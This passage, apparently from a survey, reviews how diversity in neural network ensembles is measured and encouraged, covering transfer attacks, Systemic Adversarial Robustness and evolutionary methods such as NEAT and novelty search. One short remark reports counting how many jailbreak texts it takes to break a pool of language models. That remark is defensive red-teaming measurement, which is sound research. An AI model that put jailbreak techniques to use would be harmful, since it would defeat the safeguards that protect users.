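$$(\bar{q} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (q_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (q_i - \bar{q})^2$$

If the true value is 10 and two networks predict 8 and 14, their average squared error is 10. The ensemble predicts their mean, 11, with a squared error of 1. The difference of 9 is the spread of the predictions, measured as their average squared distance from 11. This spread measures diversity without using the true value, and subtracting it from the networks' average squared error gives exactly the ensemble's squared error.

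Wood and colleagues extend this to a broad family of losses. Averaged over possible training runs, the pattern is

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}$$

Bias is the error in a network's central prediction over many training runs, and variance is the scatter of individual runs around it. Diversity is always subtracted from these terms in the ensemble's loss. Raising it reduces the loss only if bias and variance stay fixed, and changes that raise diversity usually affect them too. For example, Wood and colleagues found on MNIST that an ensemble of small networks (20 hidden units) was clearly more diverse than an ensemble of larger ones (100 hidden units) but had a higher loss.

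There is a complication for classifiers trained with cross-entropy. The exact, label-free formula requires the ensemble to combine probabilities by a normalised geometric mean. In a plain averaged ensemble, which uses the ordinary mean, the ensemble's loss still never exceeds the members' average loss, but the gap depends on the correct class $y$:

$$\text{gap} = \ln \frac{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_{i,y}}{\left(\prod_i p_{i,y}\right)^{1/M}}$$

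Three networks that assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.40 to the correct class have an average loss of 0.63. The ensemble's loss is 0.54, so the gap between the two is 0.09. The same calculation applies to attacked images, but a gap alone doesn't protect the ensemble, since every member's loss can be high at once.

### Rewarding disagreement in large networks

If disagreement between networks is useful, it seems natural to reward it during training. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on 574 ensembles, most of them with four members, using four different rewards. One of these uses the gap just described. The members learn together by minimising

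$$L = \ell(\bar{p}, y) + (\gamma + 1)\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \ell(p_i, y) - \ell(\bar{p}, y)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and the bracket is the gap. At $\gamma = 0$ the formula reduces to the average of the members' own losses, which is ordinary training. Negative values of $\gamma$ reward diversity and positive values penalise it.

The result depended on the size of the networks. Rewarding diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Of 134 ensembles of large networks, such as ResNet-18, it made 61% worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks had an accuracy of 71.49% with ordinary training. A moderate reward ($\gamma = -0.5$) lowered this to 71.10% and a strong one ($\gamma = -0.9$) to 70.16%. When diversity was penalised, ensembles of large networks did as well as before or better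 in 74% of 149 experiments.

Abe and colleagues attribute this to confidence. Large networks classify most images correctly, with probabilities close to 1. When every member of an ensemble does this for an image, the only way to make them differ is to make at least one of them less confident or wrong. Training cannot confine the extra disagreement to images that the ensemble would otherwise misclassify, because those images can't be identified in advance. Abe and colleagues checked the test images where the reward had increased diversity most, and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly. Two other results support their explanation. Large networks that predict numbers, where one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, did benefit from the reward, and it did less harm to classifiers trained to be less confident.

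Mixing architectures doesn't require making any member worse. Abe and colleagues assembled more than a thousand ensembles from a pool of 304 separately trained networks. Mixed ensembles did slightly better than uniform ones with members of equal quality. But the best ensembles overall consisted of the strongest networks, which made nearly the same predictions. The same was true on shifted test sets, including ImageNet pictures with added noise and blur.

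These experiments concern predictive diversity and accuracy without an attacker. They leave out methods that diversify gradients, features or weights, so they can't settle whether diversity improves robustness. They do show that rewarding predictive diversity lowers accuracy, mainly in the large networks that people actually use. The reward might work better on attacked images, where members are often wrong or unsure, because small networks benefited from it under those conditions. It would still lower accuracy on clean images.

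### Input gradients

Measures of error require someone to choose the attacked images first. Comparing input gradients avoids that. For networks $i$ and $j$ with input gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ at the same image, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\| \, \|g_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two networks' input gradients is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Demontis and colleagues derived that, for small perturbations, this cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that a transfer attack keeps, which makes it an attractive measure. Computing it takes one backward pass per network and image.

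Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture usually have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even a value as low as 0.1 indicates much more alignment than chance would produce. If a network masks its gradients, the cosine may mostly reflect rounding error.

The link between cosine similarity and transfer also assumes that the perturbation's overall length is limited. Under the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit, an attacker moves every colour value by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. Suppose two gradients have 101 entries. One entry is 20 in both, and the other hundred have size 1 with opposite signs in the two networks. The cosine is 0.6, which suggests that attacks transfer well. But a single sign-based step of size $\epsilon$ computed from one network's gradient changes the other's loss by $(20 - 100)\epsilon = -80\epsilon$, so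 the loss falls.

The most serious limitation is that a gradient describes the loss only near the original image. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Adversarial Defense via Integration of Multiple Dispersed Low Curvature Models*, add the next term in the approximation:

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{T} H \delta$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. Suppose two networks have losses near an image of $u + 10uv$ and $v + 10uv$, where $u$ and $v$ are the changes to two colour values. At the original image the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. After both values rise by 0.1, the gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and their cosine is 0.8. An iterated attack recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a direction that the two networks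 share only at some distance from the original image.

Zhao and colleagues tested DEG, an earlier training method that spreads the members' gradients apart. They trained ensembles of three networks, attacked each member with PGD and measured how often the resulting images fooled the other two. Their scores are shown in the table as an average rate per pair. The attack budgets correspond to roughly 2.5, 5 and 10 steps on the 255-step pixel intensity scale.

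| Average transfer rate between members | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.02 | Budget 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary training | 30.0% | 54.2% | 76.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, gradients spread apart | 19.6% | 47.3% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary training | 41.5% | 61.9% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-100, gradients spread apart | 50.8% | 73.3% | 89.1% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, spreading the gradients helped at small attack budgets and hurt at the largest, as one would expect from a local measure. Locality is a weaker explanation for the results on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, because attacks transferred more even at the smallest budget. Larger gradients might account for that, since cosine similarity ignores their size.

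### Transfer between members

A more direct approach is to attack each member and see which others fail. The results form a matrix,

$$T_{ij} = \text{share of adversarial examples made on network } i \text{ that fool network } j$$

with white-box success rates on the diagonal. The matrix is usually lopsided, like transfer itself. DVERGE, another method for training ensembles, pursues a similar aim by reducing the vulnerabilities that members share.

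Published transfer rates are not always comparable, because some are percentages of all attacked images and others are percentages of only the images that fooled the surrogate. If an attack fools its surrogate on half the images and the target on half of those, the transfer rate is 25% by the first convention and 50% by the second.

The choice of attack makes an even larger difference. ResNet-50 and a vision transformer would make an excellent pair if judged by a plain iterated attack, but in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues the stronger OPS attack transferred between them most of the time. The ranking can also change with the budget, as it does for Tiny-ImageNet in the table above. A transfer matrix therefore depends on the attack as well as the networks, and selecting networks by it may simply produce ones that resist that attack.

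Gradient masking is a particular hazard because images made on a network that masks its gradients rarely fool any network, which makes its row in the matrix look misleadingly good. The white-box attack on the network itself, recorded on the diagonal, will also fail more often than it should, which is a warning sign of masking.

Low transfer doesn't have to come from difference between the networks, even when their gradients are reliable. Zhao and colleagues' method uses two training terms. The first reduces the curvature of each network's loss, and the second makes the networks' gradients change more differently from one another. On CIFAR-100 at an attack budget of 0.01, the method cut the average transfer rate from 41.5% to 21.5%. When PGD attacked the whole ensemble at that budget, accuracy was 17.2% with ordinary training, 21.6% with only the second term and 64.5% with both. Most of the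 gain in accuracy seems to depend on the curvature term, which makes each network individually harder to fool.

The matrix also doesn't measure what happens when an attacker targets several members at once. The two trios above could have identical entries for every pair, and different numbers of attacks could still succeed against them.

### Systemic Adversarial Robustness

A measure from October 2026 replaces the comparison of pairs with a question about the whole group: how many different attacks does it take to break most of it? Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, start with a pool of $M$ networks and one image. For any altered version $x'$ within the budget, let $C(x')$ be the set of networks that it fools. Systemic Adversarial Robustness, or SAR, is the smallest number of altered versions that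 together fool a chosen share $1 - \delta$ of the pool, divided by the size of the pool:

$$\text{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M} \min_V \left\{ |V| : \left| \bigcup_{x' \in V} C(x') \right| \ge (1 - \delta)M \right\}$$

In a pool of twenty networks, a target share of 85% is seventeen networks. If one altered image is enough to fool seventeen, SAR is 1/20, or 0.05. If six images are needed, SAR is 6/20, or 0.30. Low values mean that the networks share weaknesses. Plotting SAR for different target shares produces a curve that describes the pool in more detail.

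Finding the minimum is a partial set-cover problem, in which one tries to cover a required part of a collection with as few sets as possible. Here the collection is the pool of networks, and each altered image corresponds to the set of networks it fools. The problem is hard to solve exactly because it is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known, and because nobody can list all the altered images.

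Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore estimate SAR greedily:

1. Attack all the remaining networks together. For image classifiers, they run PGD on the networks' average loss.
2. Record the resulting image and remove every network that it fools.
3. If it fools none, attack one of the remaining networks alone, and set that network aside if this fails too.
4. Repeat until the removed networks make up the target share.

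The count can only be too high, since a better search might have found images that fool more networks at once. If every joint attack fools at least $\alpha$ times as many networks as the best possible image would, the count is at most $1 + \ln(\tau)/\alpha$ times the true value, where $\tau$ is the number of networks to be fooled. Even with a perfect attack ($\alpha = 1$), the bound for seventeen networks allows a count 3.8 times the true value. In practice $\alpha$ is unknown, so a high SAR may reflect a weak attack.

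To test whether SAR reflects diversity, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues built three pools of twenty MNIST classifiers. The low-diversity pool contained networks with one hidden layer of 256 units that differed only in their random initialisation. The medium-diversity pool kept this architecture but varied the training data, its augmentation and the training settings. The high-diversity pool also varied the architecture, with sixteen convolutional networks and four of the simpler kind. Average clean accuracy was 98.0% in the low-diversity pool, 98.3% in the medium and 99.2% in the high. At a budget of 0.05, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the high-diversity pool's SAR was substantially higher than that of the other two, and it remained higher at larger budgets.

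Part of that advantage may be unrelated to diversity. SAR is 1 by definition if no set of altered images can fool the target share, so twenty identical copies of an unbreakable network would get the highest possible score. The high-diversity pool consisted mostly of convolutional networks, which may have been harder to fool individually.

The distillation experiment controls for this better, because it follows the same networks over time. In distillation, a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 teacher on MNIST, used it to label 240,000 further digits, and trained the twenty networks of the high-diversity pool on these labels. Afterwards, considerably fewer attacks were needed to fool 85% of the pool, although the success rate of attacks on individual networks hardly changed. The networks had therefore become more alike in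 their weaknesses.

They found a similar pattern in language models, where an attack is a piece of text that gets a model to comply with a harmful request. It took an average of 5.4 attacks to break all eight models in a pool before the models were trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 4.1 afterwards.

SAR describes a pool of separate systems, such as the classifiers that different companies run, and counts a network as broken if any of the attacks fools it. A voting ensemble, by contrast, classifies one image at a time, so a single image has to fool a majority of its members. Suppose the available attacks can fool networks A, B and C together, but D and E only separately. Fooling all five then takes three attacks, so SAR at full coverage is 0.6. A second pool, where the attacks can fool A and B together, C and D together, and E alone, gets the same score. Yet one image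 can defeat a majority vote of the first pool, while none of the available attacks can defeat a vote of the second. The curve separates the two pools at a target share of 60%, where the first needs one attack and the second needs two. The most relevant part of the curve for a majority vote is therefore where it shows whether one attack can fool more than half the members.

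## Evolution that rewards networks for solving what others miss

Selection on accuracy alone fills a population with near-copies of its best network. Decades before anyone described adversarial examples, researchers in evolutionary computation were finding ways to keep a population varied while still favouring accurate networks. Some methods change how the algorithm scores a network, some change the loss the network trains on, and others limit which networks compete. Researchers designed these methods to improve accuracy on ordinary data or performance in control tasks, and did not test them against attacks.

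### Dividing the credit for each image

Under plain accuracy, every network that classifies an image correctly gets a full point for it. Fitness sharing makes those networks split the point. If $S_i$ is the set of images that network $i$ classifies correctly, and $n_j$ is the number of networks that classify image $j$ correctly, the network's shared fitness is

$$f_i = \sum_{j \in S_i} \frac{1}{n_j}$$

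Take three networks and four images. A and B solve images 1, 2 and 3, while C solves only 1 and 4.

| Image | Solved by | Credit for each solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | 1/3 |
| 2 | A and B | 1/2 |
| 3 | A and B | 1/2 |
| 4 | C | 1 |

A and B each score 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2, or 4/3. C scores 1/3 + 1, which is also 4/3, though it solves fewer images. Selection on accuracy would have removed C first, even though it is the only network that solves image 4.

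The score also depends on which other networks are in the population. If a fourth network is a copy of A, the three similar networks drop to 11/12 each, while C has 5/4. Each further copy makes the copies less fit, which stops one network's descendants from taking over. The scores of the whole population add up to the coverage, which is the number of images that at least one network solves. A new network can therefore raise the total only by solving an image that all the others miss.

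An ensemble can reach high coverage by chance. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, point out that twenty networks guessing at random among ten digits would cover $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 87.8%, of the images. Coverage is also the wrong target for a majority vote. With 25 voters and two classes, fitness sharing gives the first network to solve an image a whole point, although the ensemble still loses that vote by 24 to 1. The thirteenth network to solve it gives the ensemble a majority but gets only 1/13 of a point. This mismatch matters less when the ensemble averages probabilities. Fitness sharing can also give a network a full point for memorising the wrong label of a mislabelled training image.

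The choice of images matters more to a defender than any of this. An image that every network classifies correctly gives them all the same credit, so it doesn't affect which ones survive. Fitness sharing on unaltered images therefore has the same limitation as the error statistics.

### Penalising shared errors during training

Negative correlation learning encourages difference through the training loss instead of the fitness score. The networks train at the same time, and each one's loss includes a term that depends on the others' answers. Let $f_i$ be the output of network $i$, $t$ the correct value and $\bar{f}$ the average output of all $M$ networks. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, give the loss as

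$$e_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_i - t)^2 + \lambda p_i, \qquad p_i = (f_i - \bar{f}) \sum_{j \neq i} (f_j - \bar{f})$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The networks' deviations from their own average must add up to zero, so the sum over the other networks equals $-(f_i - \bar{f})$, and the penalty is simply $-(f_i - \bar{f})^2$. It lowers a network's loss for moving away from the average. The inventors, Yong Liu and Xin Yao, treated the average as a constant when they computed the slope of the loss, which gives

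$$\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial f_i} = (f_i - t) - \lambda (f_i - \bar{f})$$

Training moves the output in the opposite direction to this slope. Suppose again that the correct value is 10 and two networks predict 8 and 14, so their average is 11. With $\lambda = 0$ the slopes are −2 and 4, and each network moves towards 10 independently. With $\lambda = 0.75$ they are 0.25 and 1.75, so both predictions fall. The network that predicts 8 moves slightly further from the correct value because the ensemble's average is too high. With $\lambda = 1$ both slopes are 1, which is the error of the average, and training treats the ensemble as one large network. With $\lambda$ above 1, the networks would keep moving apart even as their average approached the correct value.

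Another form of the penalty, $(f_i - t)\sum_{j \neq i}(f_j - t)$, uses each output's deviation from the correct value $t$. It is positive when a network errs in the same direction as the others combined, and negative when it errs in the opposite direction.

Brown and colleagues explain why this should help with a formula for the ensemble's expected squared error:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)\text{covariance}$$

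Bias and variance are averages over the members, and covariance measures how much pairs of networks vary together. In an ensemble of 25, variance is weighted by only 1/25 and covariance by 24/25. Adding members therefore makes the variance of each one almost irrelevant but doesn't reduce the errors they share. In tests on networks that predict numbers, Brown and colleagues found significant improvements over independently trained ensembles.

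These results are a poor guide to large image classifiers. Abe and colleagues tested a diversity reward with the same structure, using cross-entropy instead of squared error and $-\gamma$ instead of $\lambda$, and large classifiers usually became less accurate under it.

### The penalty and shared credit together

EENCL, the algorithm in *Evolutionary ensembles with negative correlation learning* (Liu, Yao and Higuchi, 2000), uses both ideas. It is meant to make the networks specialise in different parts of the training data. The steps below include the settings from the paper's experiments.

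1. Create 25 small networks with random weights and train them together for five passes through the data, with the penalty at $\lambda = 0.75$.
2. Pick two parents at random, each network being equally likely.
3. Copy both parents and add a random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.
4. Train the two children for five passes with the penalty, keeping the other networks' weights fixed.
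5. Compute the shared fitness of all 27 networks on the training data.
6. Keep the 25 fittest, and return to step 2 until 200 generations have passed.
7. Combine the final population into an ensemble. This can include all 25 networks. Alternatively, a clustering algorithm called k-means sorts them into groups of similar networks, and the fittest network in each group becomes its representative in the ensemble.

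Parents are chosen without regard to fitness, so selection acts only in step 6. It is weak, since only two of the 27 networks are removed in each generation. A network that survives one generation may be removed later, once others have learned to solve the same cases. Running only the representatives takes less computation than running the whole ensemble. The loss in accuracy depends on how similar the answers are within each group.

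Liu, Yao and Higuchi reported good accuracy on two real-world problems, predicting credit approval and diabetes. Their best combination rule was winner-takes-all, which uses the output of whichever network responds most strongly. This makes sense if fitness sharing produces specialists, because a single specialist can then determine the ensemble's output without a majority.

### What happened without the penalty

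EENCL contains two mechanisms for diversity, so its success doesn't show which one matters. In *Diversity creation in local search for the evolution of neural network ensembles*, Duell, Fermin and Yao (2006) set $\lambda$ to 0, which turns negative correlation learning into ordinary backpropagation, and left everything else unchanged. They ran both versions thirty times on each of four medical and financial datasets. They used the form of the penalty that measures how far outputs are from the correct value, and always combined all 25 networks.

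The table gives the accuracy when the 25 networks' outputs are averaged, and the number of test cases that all 25 got right. When networks have similar accuracy, a lower count means their errors are spread over more test cases.

| Dataset | Accuracy with penalty | Accuracy without | All 25 right, with penalty | All 25 right, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 87.6% | 87.3% | 138.8 | 139.2 |
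| Breast cancer | 97.2% | 97.2% | 219.1 | 218.1 |
| Diabetes | 76.6% | 76.3% | 86.3 | 81.6 |
| Heart disease | 78.9% | 79.3% | 29.7 | 26.1 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The number of cases that all the networks classified correctly differed significantly only on heart disease, where the networks trained without the penalty were more varied. The diabetes networks were far from identical in either version. A typical one classified about 183 test cases correctly, more than twice the number that all 25 classified correctly. Duell and colleagues also measured the correlation between the networks' outputs, which the penalty is meant to reduce. It was lower with the penalty on credit approval and breast cancer, but higher on diabetes and heart disease.

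Duell and colleagues credit fitness sharing for the networks' diversity and call it essential to the algorithm. But they never ran EENCL without it, so this is an inference. The networks also had different random starts, very short training and large mutations, any of which could have kept them different. An ensemble of 25 ordinary networks with no evolution would have been the natural comparison.

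Duell and colleagues suggest that the negative correlation penalty and fitness sharing work against each other. The penalty pushes a child's outputs away from those of the other networks, but selection discards the child unless it also solves cases that few others solve. They propose using the same measure of diversity for both the penalty and selection. Earlier work by Liu and Yao offers some indirect support for their view. In that work, negative correlation learning alone left fewer cases that all the networks got right than independent training did. That difference disappeared once evolution with fitness sharing was added.

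Later versions of EENCL changed its sources of diversity. In *Evolving a cooperative population of neural networks by minimizing mutual information*, Liu, Yao and colleagues relate shared credit to mutual information (how much one network's output reveals about another's) and make the algorithm minimise it. *Evolutionary random neural ensembles based on negative correlation learning* instead starts from networks trained on different random samples of the data and different subsets of the input features. These additions make it even harder to tell which mechanism is responsible for the result.

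### Species and their champions

Speciation sorts the population into groups of similar networks, called species, and makes the members of each species share their fitness. This requires deciding how similar two networks are, which dividing credit by image avoids.

The best-known example is NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies), which Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) introduced in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* to evolve a network's structure along with its weights. It begins with networks that have no hidden units, and mutation adds units and connections. A new unit usually lowers a network's fitness for some generations before it becomes useful, and ordinary selection would remove it in that time. Speciation gives the new structure time to develop by making each network compete mainly with similar ones.

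To compare networks with different structures, NEAT numbers every new connection when it first appears, and all descendants inherit the number. Two networks that share a number therefore share that connection by descent. The distance between them is

$$\delta = \frac{c_1 E}{N} + \frac{c_2 D}{N} + c_3 \bar{W}$$

$E$ counts the connections in one network that are numbered higher than any in the other, and $D$ counts the remaining connections that only one of the two networks has. $N$ is the number of connections in the larger network, $\bar{W}$ is the average difference between the weights of the connections they share, and the constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ set the importance of each part. A network joins the first species whose representative lies within a fixed distance of it. If there isn't one, it starts a new species.

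NEAT then divides each network's fitness by the size of its species, and gives each species offspring in proportion to its new total. This total equals the average fitness of the species before the division, so a species doesn't get more offspring just for having more members. Suppose one species has ten networks with a fitness of 0.9 each and another has two with a fitness of 0.6 each. After sharing, the totals are 0.9 and 0.6, so out of twelve places in the next generation about seven go to the first species and five to the second. Without sharing, the totals would be 9.0 and 1.2, and the second species would get one or two places.

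An ensemble can then take the best network, or champion, of each species as its members. Pardoe, Ryoo and Miikkulainen (2005), in *Evolving neural network ensembles for control problems*, did this for a simulated cart carrying a pole. The pole's length changed, and its tip had to follow a moving target. NEAT evolved controllers for 150 generations, until progress stalled. Another network then evolved for 50 generations to choose which of eight champions controlled the cart at each moment. *Searching for / utilizing diversity*, a chapter of a textbook on neuroevolution, describes the improvement as significant and immediate. The result supports keeping several specialists, but it doesn't show that their errors would cancel out in a vote, because the ensemble chose between controllers instead of combining their outputs.

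For classification, Sallam, Regazzoni and colleagues, in *Evolving Neural Networks Ensembles NNEs*, rebuilt the ensemble from the champions in every generation. They weighted each champion's output by the age, size and average fitness of its species. With a population of 100 networks, the best of ten runs produced ensembles of six or seven members on three small datasets. On the training data for Iris, a set of flower measurements, at least one of the seven members was right for each flower. On the breast cancer training data, all the members were wrong on one case. These results again measure coverage, on data that the networks had already seen. Giving more weight to large species also restores some of the influence of the most common kind of network, which fitness sharing was meant to limit.

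NEAT's distance formula compares networks' structures and weights, so like other measures of that kind, it is an unreliable guide to their answers. According to *Searching for / utilizing diversity*, NEAT's species still differ enough in behaviour for ensembles to benefit. For a defence, champions from different species would have to be fooled by different altered images, which the distance formula doesn't measure.

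### Local competition and several objectives

Crowding changes which network a child can replace without changing the fitness score. Usually, a child competes only with the most similar network in the population. Suppose a child with 92% accuracy is most similar to a network with 91%, while a very different network has 85%. Ordinary replacement would remove the network with 85%, but crowding keeps it and removes the one with 91%.

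Crowding dates from 1975 and needs little computation if the algorithm can find the nearest relative quickly. The textbook chapter notes, however, that it slows convergence but doesn't actively create diversity, so a population that starts out uniform will tend to stay that way. MAP-Elites, which keeps the best network in each cell of a grid of behaviours, also restricts competition to similar candidates.

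Multi-objective selection scores accuracy and diversity separately instead of combining them. The diversity score could be how often a network disagrees with the rest of the population. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Selection favours the networks that no other dominates, which form the Pareto front.

| Network | Accuracy | Disagreement with the others | On the front? |
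|---|---|---|---|
| W | 94% | 4% | Yes |
| X | 93% | 9% | Yes |
| Y | 92% | 7% | No, X is better on both |
| Z | 89% | 15% | Yes |

This removes the need to choose a value like $\lambda$ in advance, and the front provides a pool of candidates for an ensemble. But a network that guesses at random among ten classes also belongs on the front, with 10% accuracy and about 90% disagreement. Requiring a minimum accuracy would exclude that network, but not one that barely passes and differs from the others only by making extra mistakes. The front also becomes a poor filter when there are many objectives. According to the chapter, the usual methods work well for up to about half a dozen objectives, after which too few networks dominate any others.

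The chapter also mentions a more direct approach, scoring each network by how much it helps the ensemble, for instance by comparing the ensemble's accuracy with and without it. This would reward the thirteenth voter in the earlier example, which fitness sharing almost ignores. The drawback is that a network's score depends on the other members, so it changes whenever they do.

### Competition for resources in recent networks

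Most of the networks in these experiments were tiny. Abrantes, Lange and Tang at Sakana AI revived fitness sharing for larger ones in their algorithm M2N2. At each step, it takes two networks from an archive and cuts their lists of weights at the same random point. It then mixes the weights before the cut in one proportion and the weights after it in the reverse proportion. The new network enters the archive if it outperforms the worst one there.

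Its fitness score generalises shared credit. When answers are simply right or wrong, the score is

$$f_i = \sum_{j \in S_i} \frac{1}{n_j^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary fitness sharing, and with $\alpha = 0$ it is plain accuracy, so $\alpha$ controls how strongly the networks compete. M2N2 also chooses its second parent to complement the first. It scores each candidate by adding up the credit for examples that the candidate solves and the first parent doesn't. In the example with four images, if A is the first parent, B scores 0 and C scores 1, so C is the better partner.

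Abrantes and colleagues evolved MNIST classifiers with 19,210 weights from random starts, using mutation and merging but no gradient descent. M2N2 reached a clearly higher test accuracy than the other merging methods. An ordinary genetic algorithm with the same crossover did better early on than one without crossover, but its population lost coverage and settled on a worse solution. Lowering $\alpha$ step by step also made M2N2 converge earlier and on worse solutions. The choice of partner and the random cut made little difference here, so the competition seems to have mattered most. Lowering $\alpha$ weakens fitness sharing and leaves everything else unchanged, which is the kind of test EENCL lacked, although M2N2 is a different algorithm.

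The same pattern appeared when they merged two language models, one good at mathematics and the other at a web-shopping task. Each had seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. Averaged over the two tasks and three runs, M2N2 scored 63.5, M2N2 without the choice of complementary partners scored 63.0, and the ordinary genetic algorithm scored 60.1. The original models scored 37.1 and 47.6.

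M2N2, however, uses diversity only to produce a single merged network. In the MNIST runs, disagreement within the archive rose sharply at first, then declined as weaker networks dropped out. Merging may even make a diverse ensemble harder to evolve, because it fails when two networks have diverged too far. Abrantes and colleagues suspect that networks evolving together face pressure to stay compatible, since one that diverges too far can no longer produce useful offspring. They haven't tested this. If they are right, merging would tend to keep the networks' internal features similar, and those shared features may be what lets one altered image fool several networks.

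## Evolution that searches for difference, and how ensemble members are chosen

Fitness sharing and speciation still reward accuracy, and only stop one kind of network from crowding out the rest. Novelty search selects networks for being unlike any found before. MAP-Elites keeps the best network of each kind that the designer has defined. Both produce more networks than an ensemble needs, so the members still have to be chosen, and one method designs the whole search around that choice.

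### Novelty search

Novelty search ignores performance, so it can pass through the poor intermediate designs that ordinary selection would remove. As Mouret and Clune (2015) describe it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, the user defines a distance between behaviours, and the algorithm tries to produce as many different behaviours as possible. The novelty of a network is its average distance $d$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$:

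$$N_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} d(i, \mu_j)$$

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier networks, which discourages the search from producing networks similar to those it has already found. With $k = 2$, a network whose nearest neighbours are 0.1 and 0.2 away scores 0.15. One whose nearest neighbours are 0.5 and 0.6 away scores 0.55 and is more likely to become a parent.

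Cardoso, Hart and colleagues applied novelty search to image classifiers in *Using novelty search to explicitly create diversity in ensembles of classifiers*, where they measured the distance between two networks by how much their errors differ. Cardoso, Hart and Pitt (2025) later compared six distances in *Improving Novelty Search with a Surrogate Model and Accuracy Objectives*. Four of them use the counts introduced earlier. Out of $N$ images, both networks are right on $r$, both are wrong on $w$, and exactly one is right on the remaining $s + t$.

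The distances behave very differently on good and bad networks. If errors are independent, two networks that are each right on 90 of 100 images have $r = 81$, $w = 1$ and $s + t = 18$. Two networks that guess among ten classes, and are each right on 10 of the images, have $r = 1$, $w = 81$ and the same $s + t$. The last column gives the median accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ensembles that Cardoso and colleagues evolved with each distance.

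| Distance | Accurate pair | Guessing pair | Evolved ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, $(s+t)/N$ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 86.3% |
| Among images that at least one gets right, $(s+t)/(r+s+t)$ | 0.18 | 0.95 | 67.3% |
| Among images that at least one gets wrong, $(s+t)/(w+s+t)$ | 0.95 | 0.18 | 90.6% |
| Cosine distance between lists of errors, $1 - w/\sqrt{(w+s)(w+t)}$ | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90.1% |

The second distance gives its highest scores to networks that are rarely right about the same image, which networks can most easily achieve by being wrong about most images. Members of its ensembles had an average accuracy of 19.5%. The two distances that worked best favour accurate networks, though neither measures accuracy directly. The fifth distance, an average of the second and third, reached 84.0%. The sixth compares only architectures, using the networks' layer sizes and dropout rates (how often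 training switches units off at random). It reached 80.4%, ten points below the best error-based distance. The gap was about thirteen points on CIFAR-100 and about four on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

Cardoso and colleagues then ran the same search with accuracy as the only goal. They expected the ensembles to be less diverse and therefore worse, but they scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and were about as good as the best from novelty search on all three datasets. The members' accuracy and the measured distances between them were also nearly the same. The researchers propose a "diversity-accuracy duality", in which the two goals are interchangeable through a process that nobody yet understands.

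The formulas may explain part of this. If the networks' errors are independent, the third distance rises from 0.67 when both networks are 50% accurate to 0.95 when both are 90% accurate, so searching for a large distance partly selects for accuracy. That is fine for someone who wants an accurate ensemble, but if the distance is measured on unaltered images, it gives a defender little beyond what selecting for accuracy would.

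### Estimating distance without training

Computing an error distance requires two trained networks. The first version of the method therefore trained every network in every generation, which limited it to a few short generations. Cardoso, Hart and colleagues (2022) removed this step in *Augmenting Novelty Search with a Surrogate Model to Engineer Meta-Diversity in Ensembles*. A surrogate model, in this sense, is a cheap stand-in for an expensive measurement and has nothing to do with the surrogate network that an attacker uses. The 2025 paper sets out the procedure:

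1. Draw 3,200 architectures at random from the search space, train them all and record which validation images each one gets wrong.
2. Pair the networks at random and compute the six distances for each pair.
3. Train a random forest to predict these distances from the two architectures' descriptions.
4. Run novelty search on untrained architectures with the predicted distances. Tournaments choose the parents by novelty, and mutation adds or removes a block of layers, resizes one or swaps two neighbours. There is no crossover, because the aim is to spread the population out.
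5. In each generation, add the architecture furthest from those in an elite archive to that archive. At the end, take the 40 most distant from the rest.
6. Train these 40 networks, and fit a linear model on validation images to weight their outputs.

The predictions can be fairly rough, since the search uses them only to rank which networks are closer than others. In a small search of ten generations with thirty networks each, the predictor cut the median running time from 13.5 hours to 81 minutes. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 83.9%, which Cardoso and colleagues attribute to a better way of picking the final ensemble.

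The tenfold speed-up excludes the time spent on step 1. Training forty sample networks took about eight hours, so all 3,200 needed about 27 days of machine time, spread over a cluster. At the savings above, the predictor would recover that time after about 53 small searches. It makes more sense for the full-sized search, where 100 generations of 100 networks would otherwise require up to 10,000 training runs. Many searches can also share one predictor.

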